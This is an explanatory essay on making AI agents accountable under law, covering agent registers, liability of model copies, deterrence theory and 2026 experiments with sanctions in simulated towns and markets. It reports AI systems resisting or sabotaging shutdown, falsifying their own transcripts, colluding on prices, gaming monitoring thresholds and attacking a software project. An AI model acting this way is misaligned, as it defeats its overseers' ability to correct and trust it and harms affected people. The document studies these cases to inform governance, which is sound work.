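Both rules come from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Kolt uses this law as a guide to AI agents but does not suggest that it already binds them, since it assumes that the principal and the delegate are both legal persons.

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or which methods are off limits. A human delegate would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, tell the user about important facts, and put the user's interests first. The delegate could appoint a sub-delegate only if the user seemed to have agreed, or in an emergency when the user was out of reach, and would answer to the user for what the sub-delegate did. If developers built AI agents to follow similar rules, an agent could not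 create helpers freely, and each helper's actions would be traceable to the operator.

Kolt doubts that the usual ways of making delegates do their duty will work on AI agents. Principals often use incentives, such as a share of the profits, but money does not necessarily motivate an AI agent. A developer could try to change that, but this would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency exists to control. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI agents cause harm more through incompetence than disloyalty.

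Kolt argues that monitoring is no easier, because a person who checks everything an agent does loses much of the benefit of using one, and AI monitors may share the agent's faults.

Enforcement normally means dismissing delegates, imposing legal penalties on them or damaging their reputations. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and some agents may resist. Fines, prison and disgrace would not obviously deter an agent that does not value money, freedom or reputation.

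Kolt's point about incompetence has held up least well. The agents that METR investigated after the Hugging Face attack worked hard to falsify their own transcripts, which doesn't look like a lack of skill. The rest of Kolt's case is stronger, though experiments can help to show whether AI agents respond to penalties. Kolt's proposals include making AI agents more visible, partly by giving them identifiers.

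### Number plates for AI agents

Anyone can read a car's number plate, but in Britain only the police and others with a good reason can find out who keeps the car. The plate does not show who was driving, so the law requires the keeper to tell the police who was driving when they ask.

An identifier for an AI agent could work in much the same way. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching identifiers to instances, such as a single chat session, and compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) would use an identifier to link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) lists further details that a record could hold, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds a link between each sub-agent and the agent it came from. Together they suggest a record like this:

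| Entry in the record | What an investigator could do with it | Nearest equivalent for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Unique number | Tell the agent from others that use the same model | Plate number |
| Person or company in control | Find somebody to question or sue | Registered keeper |
| Model and version | Find other agents that may have the same fault | Make and model |
| Dates of creation and expiry | Check whether the agent existed at the time | Date of registration |
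| Parent agent | Trace a sub-agent back to its operator | None |
| Limits on its authority | Spot an action that nobody authorised | None |

A number that an agent simply states is easy to fake, so Arbel and colleagues propose a register that uses cryptographic keys:

1. The owner registers and the agent receives a secret key. The register publishes a matching public key.
2. The agent signs each action with its secret key.
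3. A bank or website checks the signature against the register, which takes a fraction of a second, and confirms that the agent has authority for this action.
4. An agent that creates a sub-agent gives it a token with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.
5. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the token back to the main key, and from there to the owner.

This would produce a much better trail than the police usually have. But a signature shows only which key an agent used. A stolen key, like the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face attack, would lead an investigator to the victim of the theft.

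The register also needs rules about who can see what. Arbel and colleagues would let a business confirm that an agent's credentials are valid without learning who owns it, much as a shop can accept a card while the bank keeps the cardholder's details. Investigators could obtain the owner's name through a legal process. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* supports this caution, warning that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

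The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register. In the United States, PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that the senator was preparing legislation. The bill would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would let people register an "agent code" linking an AI agent to a person (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Authorities could use the code to look up whom the agent was acting for. At first, individuals could register only one agent each, and companies could register none, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The experts in that article fear that the scheme will create security risks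 and fail to meet its goals. A single code per person would also do little to distinguish one sub-agent from another, so it would provide limited identification at best.

An unregistered agent could still send email, publish on its own website, or run on its operator's own computer with a model that anyone can download. Arbel and colleagues expect a voluntary register to fail because people whom an agent harms by accident never had a chance to ask for its credentials, some agents will lie about who they are, and some businesses would prefer not to know. They therefore want the law to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them, perhaps starting with areas such as finance and healthcare.

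AI agents differ from cars in that a police officer can see when a car has no plate, but an agent without an identifier can pass for a person. Arbel and colleagues do not want to place new identity checks on humans, so an agent that claims to be human would not have to show any identification. Closing this gap would mean asking people to prove that they are human, which would be a serious loss of privacy for someone who only wants to post a comment. A register is therefore most useful where businesses already check identities, as banks do. It might have given the maintainer the operator's name within days, but only if GitHub had required agents to be registered.

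### Whether copies should answer for one another

Under frankpledge, a system of law enforcement in medieval England, most men and boys over twelve had to belong to a tithing, a group of about ten. If one member committed an offence, the others had to bring him to court or pay a fine, so enforcement did not depend on finding the offender first. Copies of one AI model look like a natural tithing because they are more alike than any ten villagers.

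The tithing worked because its members could police one another. They lived close together, knew who was likely to cause trouble, and could seize a man before he ran away. They also wanted to avoid fines. An AI instance drafting a contract in Oslo usually cannot see what another instance is doing in Lima or stop it. Deleting the first because of what the second did would give neither a reason to behave better, unless they cared about each other or about some shared goal.

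Whether to treat copies of an AI system as one offender or many depends on whether they share goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes achieves nothing. If each is happy as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, punishing only one is equally useless, because she will gladly take the blame while the other carries on, so the law has to punish both.

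The evidence that AI models care about their copies is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. That is one explanation, but the extra sentence also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, and models often react to wording.

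A better reason to treat copies as a group is that they may share a fault. Investigators ground every 747 if they find a crack caused by the wing's design, but only the affected plane if a mechanic left a bolt loose. With an AI agent, investigators can often find out which kind of fault they have by running the model again, which no court could do with a human suspect. Suppose that 40 of 100 fresh copies attack the maintainer when they have Rathbun's character file, and none do without it. The file is then a large part of the cause, and the operator bears much of the responsibility, though the developer should explain why its model follows such a file so readily. If 40 copies attack him *without* the file, the fault lies mainly with the model, and the developer should fix or withdraw every copy. How far investigators can rely on these results depends on how realistic the experiment is.

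So copies of one model suit collective repair better than collective guilt. Arbel and colleagues propose a closer match for the tithing, the "A-corp", which is a registered company that humans own and AI agents run. Anything an agent does with the company's credentials counts as the company's act, so the company cannot blame a rogue sub-agent and pays any damages from its own funds. Agents that need those funds to pursue their goals therefore have a reason to choose their helpers carefully and check their work, as members of a tithing had reason to watch their neighbours. Companies that choose badly should run out of money and disappear. This mechanism depends on AI agents acting to protect the money, which is not certain.

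In May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

### Whether the agent should have duties of its own

Many lawyers would hold only humans and firms liable. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose treating AI systems as agents without legal personality and attributing the systems' conduct to identifiable humans. They argue that an AI system's lack of a mind is no obstacle, because courts have always inferred or assigned intent for practical purposes, as they do with companies.

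History also supports this view. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. All of them acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and declaring it a legal person would not create one. Kolt also notes the worry that people will blame an AI agent for their own decisions.

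Arbel and colleagues reply that holding humans liable will often not be enough. The operator may be abroad, dead, broke or impossible to find, and even a careful operator cannot foresee everything an agent will do. Arbel and colleagues ask readers to imagine a law that can punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees commits murder. The employee could have chosen not to kill, but the company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned.

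This is a good argument for influencing the agent directly, but giving the agent its own assets can leave victims without full compensation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps. If an A-corp with $10,000 causes $1 million of harm, its victims recover at most one percent of their losses unless a court makes the owner pay the rest, which courts can sometimes do when a company has too little capital. Requiring the money in advance is more dependable. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for two tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, and full registration also requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available for claims.

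A legislature could also place duties on AI agents without giving them property or personhood. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) observes that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so AI agents have no legal duties to follow. If they did, developers would have a definite standard to build towards. A court could also find that an agent had broken the law without proof that any human meant it to, and then decide whether the operator or the developer should pay.

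This combination looks better than either extreme because it sets a standard for the agent's conduct and still holds people and companies financially liable. It would not have solved the maintainer's problem, though, because even if a court had ruled the post unlawful, it would still have needed the operator's name.

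## Setting penalties, and testing whether AI systems respond to them

Once a court or regulator knows who committed an offence, it can impose a penalty. Economists have a simple rule for how large the penalty must be to deter. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI agents behave as the rule predicts.

### When an offence pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, criminals differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and need not have unusual motives.

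In its simplest form, the rule compares the gain from an offence, *b*, with the expected sanction, which is the chance of a sanction, *p*, multiplied by its size, *f*. The offender acts if

b > p × f

Suppose an offence is worth 10 to the offender, the fine is 100, and the chance of having to pay it is 5 percent. The expected fine is 5, which is less than the offender gains, so the offence is profitable on average. An enforcer can make it unprofitable by raising either the chance or the fine, but raising the fine works only if the offender can pay.

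| Situation | Chance of sanction | What the offender would lose | Expected sanction | Does an offence worth 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes |
| Higher chance | 12% | 100 | 12 | No |
| Higher fine | 5% | 240 | 12 | No |
| Higher fine, but the offender has only 40 | 5% | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| Higher chance, and the offender has only 40 | 30% | 40 | 12 | No |

For an offender with only 40 to lose, a fine of a million is no worse than a fine of 40. To deter an offence worth 10, the enforcer therefore has to raise the chance of a sanction above 25 percent. If the offence were worth 50, even certain punishment would fail, because the offender would still come out 10 ahead. Similarly, a fine can't deter the AI-run company with $10,000 in the previous section whenever it could gain more than $10,000 by breaking the law. An AI agent with no property can't be fined,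 so a sanction would have to take away something else that affects its choices, such as computing time or access to a market.

Raising fines seems cheaper for the enforcer than catching more offenders, which takes more police, judges and juries. A legislature can double a fine by changing a number. Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders but punished those they convicted harshly. One drawback is that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is so severe.

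Another is that offenders may not weigh the chance and the size of a penalty equally. The simple rule treats a doubled chance and a doubled fine as equivalent. Becker's full version does not, because it measures how much a loss hurts:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here *Y* is the income from the offence and *U* converts income into satisfaction. If each extra pound of fine hurts less than the one before, the offender will mind a 10 percent rise in the chance of a fine more than a 10 percent rise in the fine. Becker calls such people risk preferrers, and cites studies of seven serious crimes across American states in which offenders usually responded more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

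### Certainty and severity

Later research on people mostly supports this. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in 2013. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, gives the main conclusion that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that certainty deters, and little evidence that harsher penalties add much. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

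Nagin later narrowed the claim in *Deterrence*, arguing that the certainty of *apprehension* deters people, whatever the consequences. Most of the deterrent effect therefore comes from the police, since judges see only people who have already been caught.

Part of the explanation is that criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes, so they may never hear that a legislature has added five years to a sentence. NIJ also reports that harsher punishments do not "chasten" the people who receive them, and that prison may make some of them more likely to reoffend. An AI agent that reoffends straight after a sanction would therefore be more like a human offender than it might seem.

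### Inspectors respond too

Becker's rule takes the chance of a sanction as given. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, objected that police, unlike the weather, respond to what people do. For example, they have less reason to patrol when drivers keep to the speed limit. Tsebelis called the mistake of ignoring this response the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who wrongly assumed he was alone on his island.

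The alternative is to model enforcement as a game between two players who respond to each other. An inspection costs the inspector *c*, and catching a violation earns the inspector a reward *r*, such as credit from a superior. The fine is larger than the gain from violating, and *r* is larger than *c*.

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Operator violates | Operator gets b − f, inspector gets r − c | Operator gets b, inspector gets 0 |
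| Operator complies | Operator gets 0, inspector gets −c | Both get 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the operator complies. Inspecting is then a waste of money, so the inspector stops, and the operator goes back to violating. The game settles only when each side mixes its choices so that the other has nothing to gain by changing:

1. The operator is indifferent between violating and complying when b − (inspection rate × f) = 0, so the inspection rate is b/f.
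2. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when (violation rate × r) − c = 0, so the violation rate is c/r.

If the operator gains 10 from a violation and the fine is 100, the inspector inspects 10 percent of the time. If an inspection costs the inspector 1 and a catch is worth 5, the operator violates 20 percent of the time. Doubling the fine to 200 halves the inspection rate to 5 percent but leaves the violation rate at 20 percent, because the fine does not appear in the formula for violations. Tsebelis (1990) argues that this finding on penalties holds under a wide variety of conditions. Tsebelis also shows that rewarding compliance does not reduce violations either.

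An enforcer can reduce violations in this game only by changing the *inspector's* incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the reward for a catch halves the violation rate to 10 percent. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) describes the general pattern, in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. If this is right, making AI agents' logs easier to read would reduce violations more than harsher penalties would.

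The result depends on some strong assumptions, including that the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. If the inspector could credibly promise to check 12 percent of operators permanently, the operator would face Becker's problem again and would comply, since the expected fine of 12 exceeds the gain of 10. Human inspectorates find such promises hard to keep, because a budget for finding violations looks wasteful once there are none to find. An overseer of AI agents, however, can write the rate into software and publish it. Doubling the fine would then be useful, because the overseer could check 6 percent instead of 12 and deter violations just as well.

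*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) uses tax evasion to raise a different objection, that the two sides' payoffs are not independent. If fines go to the authority that employs the inspectors, for example, doubling the fine may also increase the reward for catching someone, in which case the violation rate will fall.

People also seem to reason less strategically than the theory requires. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested Tsebelis's prediction in two laboratory experiments. They concluded that punishment does deter people, because people do not think through how others will respond. A capable AI agent might think it through better, in which case the prediction would fit AI agents more closely than it fits people. This is a guess that needs testing before anyone relies on it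 or dismisses it.

### What deterrence needs from an AI agent

A parking fine deters drivers who know about it, would rather keep the money and remember their last fine. An AI agent has to meet similar conditions for a penalty to deter it.

The agent must foresee the sanction. This is probably easier to arrange than with people, because an operator can put the rule, the penalty and the odds of detection into the instructions the agent reads before every decision. But the agent must also recognise that the rule covers what it is about to do.

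For a penalty to work, the prospect of it must change what the AI agent does. An agent instructed to maximise profit has a reason to avoid fines, but one instructed to finish a task at any cost may pay them and carry on.

To be deterred from offending again, an agent must also retain what it learned from the punishment. A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, normally don't change while it is in use. The model adapts to its current input, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has saved, so it can learn from a punishment only while that input mentions the punishment. Memory matters less for deterring a first offence, since a clear statement of the penalty could be enough.

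Criminologists have begun to ask how much of what they know about people applies to AI systems. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Gian Maria Campedelli observes that language models learn from human writing, so they may behave in human ways and existing theories may fit them. He expects the resemblance to weaken as developers train models on more model-written text. He also points out that AI agents have no guilt or empathy, which may change how rewards and punishments affect them. People usually pick up criminal habits from a few close associates, but AI agents could imitate one another much faster and in far greater numbers.

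Campedelli also distinguishes two ways AI agents come to break rules. Somebody may design an agent to do harm, or harmful behaviour may emerge from the interactions of agents that nobody designed to cause harm, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. The distinction matters for deterrence because an agent designed to do harm may treat sanctions as an expected part of its task. Two experiments from 2026 each cover one of these cases.

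### A town with a known troublemaker

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compares deterrence with prevention in a simulated town. The researchers modelled the town on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which AI agents could commit crimes and nobody enforced the rules. In that simulation, all ten agents in a town run by xAI's Grok model died within four days. The original software was not public, so the researchers rebuilt the town from its published prompts, characters and logs.

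The simulated town had ten agents and 25 places. All ten agents used the same Grok model, which the researchers chose as a worst case, but each had its own written character. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour and could use any of 39 tools for actions such as talking, working, voting and moving. Four of the tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Agents needed energy to stay alive and bought it with credits, which they could earn by working.

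Study 1 tested prevention in 21 runs of three simulated days each. In three runs, software checked every action and blocked all 87 attempts at the four types of crime, so no crimes took place. One of these towns still collapsed because agents ran out of energy. In another three runs, the software recorded and cryptographically signed every action but did nothing with the record. The results did not differ meaningfully from those in a town without enforcement.

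The remaining typed settings in Study 1 allowed a limited number of crimes, based on Australian victimisation rates multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100. The software never let the agents exceed a limit, but in one run they used up their allowance of intimidation and moved on to punching. Blocking only the most common offence may therefore lead to more of another.

Study 2 added penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues first made crime worth committing. A punch or an act of intimidation now earned 80 points of "Influence", which raised an agent's pay, and a theft could bring in up to 40 credits. Victims and witnesses could report crimes at the police station, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. The researchers compared four arrangements, with five runs of three days each:

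| Arrangement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalties, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Penalties, with proof from the signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Software refuses every crime | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Witness reports succeeded as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over comparable crimes, from 6.5 percent of the time for arson to 48.6 percent for intimidation. The signed record proved every report that matched a crime.

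Anchor was an agent instructed in its written character to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through "physical confrontations". It committed 827 of the 917 crimes in Study 2, counting six further runs in which Influence had no effect on pay. It committed more of them in the towns with penalties than in the town without. Retaliation accounts for some of the difference, since offenders later committed 28 crimes against agents who had reported them under witness proof, and 33 under the signed record. Chance may account for much of the rest. With one random starting point, the signed-record town had 123 crimes and the witness town had 21. With another, the signed-record town had 2 and the witness town had 65.

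Few victims walked to the police station, so most crimes in Study 2 went unreported and unpunished. Study 3 gave deterrence a fairer trial by letting agents report from anywhere. It compared the two kinds of proof in five pairs of two-day runs:

| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
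| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |
| Crimes against agents who had reported | 15 | 17 |

The signed-record town had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs. The record did not prove three of the reports, and none of those three matched a crime. But Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, so a typical offender committed another crime on its next turn. Of the eight sanctions with no later crime, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to commit one.

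### Did the penalties fail, or were they too small?

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the sanctions did not deter the agent that received them. But they also calculate that the expected penalty was smaller than the gain from crime. An act of intimidation earned 80 Influence, and a proven report took 210 from the offender. Victims or witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 in the town with the signed record and about 34 in the town with witnesses. By Becker's rule, a perfectly calculating criminal would also have kept offending in both towns.

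For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report more than 38 percent of these crimes with the signed record, or about 78 percent with witnesses. The researchers could instead have raised the penalty to 400 Influence. With the signed record and a one-in-three chance of a report, the expected penalty would then have been about 132, well above the gain. Without a test in which the expected penalty exceeds the gain, Anchor's persistence does not establish that AI agents ignore penalties.

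Other evidence does suggest that Anchor was indifferent to them. In its reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict, which was what its character wanted. Removing part of the reward for crime also made no clear difference. In the six runs where Influence had no effect on pay, crime was lower than in the matching run three times and higher three times. An agent that does not respond to the reward for a crime is unlikely to respond to a fine in the same currency.

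The other nine agents, by contrast, may have been deterred by the greater certainty of punishment. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witness proof and 9 with the signed record. In Study 3, they again committed fewer crimes in the signed-record town, 11 compared with 28. But these numbers are small, and with so few runs Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

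They also note that they cannot separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. Agents in the signed-record town read that "a reported crime is always proven", while those in the other town read only that it might be. This makes it hard to tell whether the record itself helped. It matters less for deterrence, which works through what offenders expect, but the agents may also have read that statement as a hint to behave.

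The experiment has other limits. It used one Grok model, which does not reason at length before it acts, and nearly all the crime came from one agent instructed to cause conflict. The runs were too short to show slow effects such as a lost reputation. In these three studies, an honest central system judged every report, an assumption the researchers dropped in a fourth. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol that produced the signed record, and all three designed the software rules that blocked crimes. To guard against bias, they registered their plans in advance, reported every run and published their code and data.

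### Fines in a simulated market

Deterrence worked much better in a market experiment published in January 2026 as part of the *Institutional AI* project. Language models ran two competing firms that each made the same two products. In every round, each model chose how much of each product its firm would make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than the other. If each makes only its cheaper product, both become monopolists and can charge more. An earlier study had found that language models settle into this arrangement without being told to collude or talking to each other. Campedelli describes such misconduct as emerging from the interaction, so it can happen even if nobody designs an agent to collude.

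The researchers compared three versions of the market, running each 90 times. In one, the models had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions prohibited it and warned that somebody might be monitoring them. In the third, software monitored each firm's output for signs of collusion and imposed escalating penalties: a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of the round's profits, and finally suspension from the market. Before each decision, the models read a notice giving their current status, any penalties and how to return to good standing.

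The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much the firms specialised and how much of each product came from one firm, compared with what independent competition would produce.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

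The written ban made no reliable difference. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, collusion was higher with the ban than without it. Penalties reduced the average score for all three models in the experiment (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and for all three mixed pairs.

The design follows Becker's rule, so the researchers expected collusion to stop when the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size at least equalled the extra profit from colluding. If a firm earns $1,000 a round by colluding and $800 by competing, it gains $200 by colluding. A 35 percent fine costs the firm $350, so it deters collusion only if the chance of being fined is at least 57 percent. A 100 percent fine costs $1,000, so a 20 percent chance is enough.

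Reading the rules was not enough to make most firms comply. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round, so the experiment mainly shows that penalties can correct models after they have started to collude. In one run, a firm using GPT-5 Mini had paid more than $3,000 in penalties by round 25 and was still subject to fines of 100 percent.

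The notices also make the result harder to interpret. Besides listing penalties, they included an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a count of the clean rounds the firms needed. This feedback on how to comply might have reduced collusion without any fines. The written ban is not a good control for this, because its wording never changed in response to what a firm did. A fourth version, with the same notices but no money at stake, would help separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the fines.

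The software also looked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm that found another way to keep prices high might have avoided both the fines and a bad score. The researchers accept that models could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in several ways that Becker's rule, and the conditions for deterring an AI agent, would lead one to expect.

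| | Simulated town | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|
| What the main offender's instructions asked for | Conflict | Profit |
| What a penalty took away | Influence, which raised an agent's pay | Profit |
| How the enforcer found violations | An agent had to report them | Software checked every round |
| Did the offence still pay? | Yes, on the researchers' own estimate | Less often, as fines rose to all of a round's profit |
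| What reminded the offender of past penalties | Its own record of events | A notice before every decision |

The most important difference is probably in the instructions. In the market, the penalty took away what the models had been asked to maximise. In the town, it took something that Anchor's character had no particular interest in, and may even have provided the conflict the character was looking for. The market result supports Hyland-Wood and colleagues' suggestion that deterrence in AI agents may depend more on "what the agent is told it wants" than on what happens to it.

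In an experiment called Law in Silico, agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they believed punishments were harsher, contrary to what most research on people would predict. Each agent made only one decision, and it may have been acting out how a sensible citizen is supposed to respond. In another experiment, 18 agents traded in a marketplace. A mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

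Penalties for AI agents thus look most promising where the operator has given the agent a measurable goal, the penalty reduces its success at that goal, and detection does not depend on complaints. Automated trading and pricing meet these conditions fairly well. An agent set up to commit fraud does not, unless the penalty makes the fraud itself unprofitable. For such an agent, it makes more sense to deter the person who set it up.

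### Deterring a system and retraining it

Developers usually retrain a model when they find that it misbehaves. Retraining changes the model's parameters, and so changes how it tends to act even when there is no threat of a penalty. Deterrence, by contrast, leaves the model as it is and gives it a reason to act differently. Retraining is easy to confuse with punishment because one common method scores a model's actions and makes the low-scoring ones less likely.

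In the market experiment, the parameters of the firms' models stayed the same throughout, so if the researchers had switched off the monitoring and deleted the notices and the models' saved notes, nothing would have remained to discourage collusion. For future work, the researchers suggest using the record of violations and penalties to train models, either to copy firms that complied or to maximise profit after penalties.

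The two training methods could have different results. Becker's arithmetic still applies to a model that learns to maximise profit after penalties. If collusion earns 10, and training catches it 5 percent of the time and imposes a fine of 100, the average reward for colluding is 5, so training will strengthen the habit. A large enough fine would make this average negative, but the model would still do best by colluding in ways that the detector misses. Training a model to copy compliant behaviour avoids this incentive, but it depends on correctly identifying the firms that complied.

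Retraining also has a wider effect than a sanction. When a developer retrains a model and replaces the old version, every new instance changes, whereas a fine affects only one agent, and only for as long as that agent has a record of it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic replayed an incident where one of its Claude models had attacked a real software project. The model from the incident began the attack in 83 percent of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0 to 13 percent. The newer models differ in many ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one change in training, and some of the models may have recognised the replay as a test.

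An outside enforcer usually cannot retrain a model, because developers control the parameters of most leading models. It can fine an agent's account, cut off its access, or order the operator to stop using the agent or change its instructions. Changing the instructions is sometimes the obvious remedy, though it is neither deterrence nor retraining. After 54 sanctions had failed to change Anchor's behaviour, someone could have tried deleting the instructions that told it to seek conflict.

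## Designing AI systems to obey the law

Penalties act on an AI agent that already exists, whatever its goals. Its developer can act earlier by building an agent that will not break the law even when it would gain by doing so. Human institutions mostly lack this option. Parents, schools and employers shape people's characters, but slowly and with uncertain results, and no government designs its own citizens. Governments that wanted to prevent crime without relying on threats have usually changed people's surroundings instead.

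### Removing the opportunity

The criminologist Ronald Clarke, who worked at Britain's Home Office in the 1970s, helped to develop this approach under the name situational crime prevention. Many offences depend on an easy opportunity, so removing the opportunity can prevent the offence without changing anyone's character. For example, West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and car theft fell sharply. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones.

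The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a similar point about software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). Law, social norms and prices all influence what people do, and so does the design of the place where they do it. On a computer network, that design is the code. A law against reading other people's files threatens a penalty afterwards, whereas a password stops most people from reading them, including people who have never heard of the law.

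Lessig was uneasy about this power. A company can change its code overnight without telling anyone, whereas a legislature debates its laws in public. Code can also be stricter than the law it enforces. Software that stops people from copying an e-book also stops a teacher from copying a short passage, even though copyright law may allow it.

In the previous section's simulated town, software successfully blocked every crime, but the town had only four crimes, each with its own tool. Real offences are harder to pick out because an AI agent can use the same email function to confirm a delivery or to defraud a pensioner, and blocking the function stops both. To tell them apart, something has to understand what the agent is doing and how the law applies to it, and that could be the agent itself.

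### What law-following AI would require

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI systems to obey the law. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code, and many doubted that this could be done well. One of them, Mark Chinen, warned that law "cannot always be reduced to a set of rules of decision". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that AI models can now read laws in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate them. A capable agent could also look up recent cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

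They want AI agents to obey only some laws, starting with the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They are unsure how much further the list should go, or where to require law-following agents apart from high-stakes settings such as government.

The law would place duties directly on AI agents, in addition to holding people and companies liable. It would also require developers to design agents that reliably fulfil those duties, with "a strong motivation to obey the law" among their basic drives.

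A law-following AI agent is loyal to its principal, but only within the law. *Law-Following AI* contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is equally loyal but treats the law as one more risk to manage. A competent henchman often obeys the law, and the article compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo.

| What the principal asks for | AI henchman | Law-following agent |
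|---|---|---|
| Something lawful | Does it | Does it |
| Something illegal that would probably cost the principal more than it gains | Refuses | Refuses |
| Something illegal and profitable that nobody is likely to discover | Does it | Refuses |
| Something that may or may not be legal | Weighs the danger to the principal | May go ahead if the legal risk is small enough |

The henchman is Becker's rational offender working for somebody else. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar figure, a "bad man" who cares about the law only as a prediction of what the courts will do to him. Most people obey the law partly because they fear the consequences and partly because they respect it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents without that respect to break the law more readily than people do.

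Designing AI systems to obey the law matters most in government. A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs officials to carry it out, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI systems designed only to follow instructions would carry out the illegal order. Penalties after the fact are also weak in government, because American law often gives officials and the state immunity from lawsuits.

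O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the requirement. Fines and liability could discourage people from building, owning or using henchmen. Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting would first have to show that it follows the law. Henchmen's actions could also be denied legal effect, and technical controls could keep henchmen off large computing systems.

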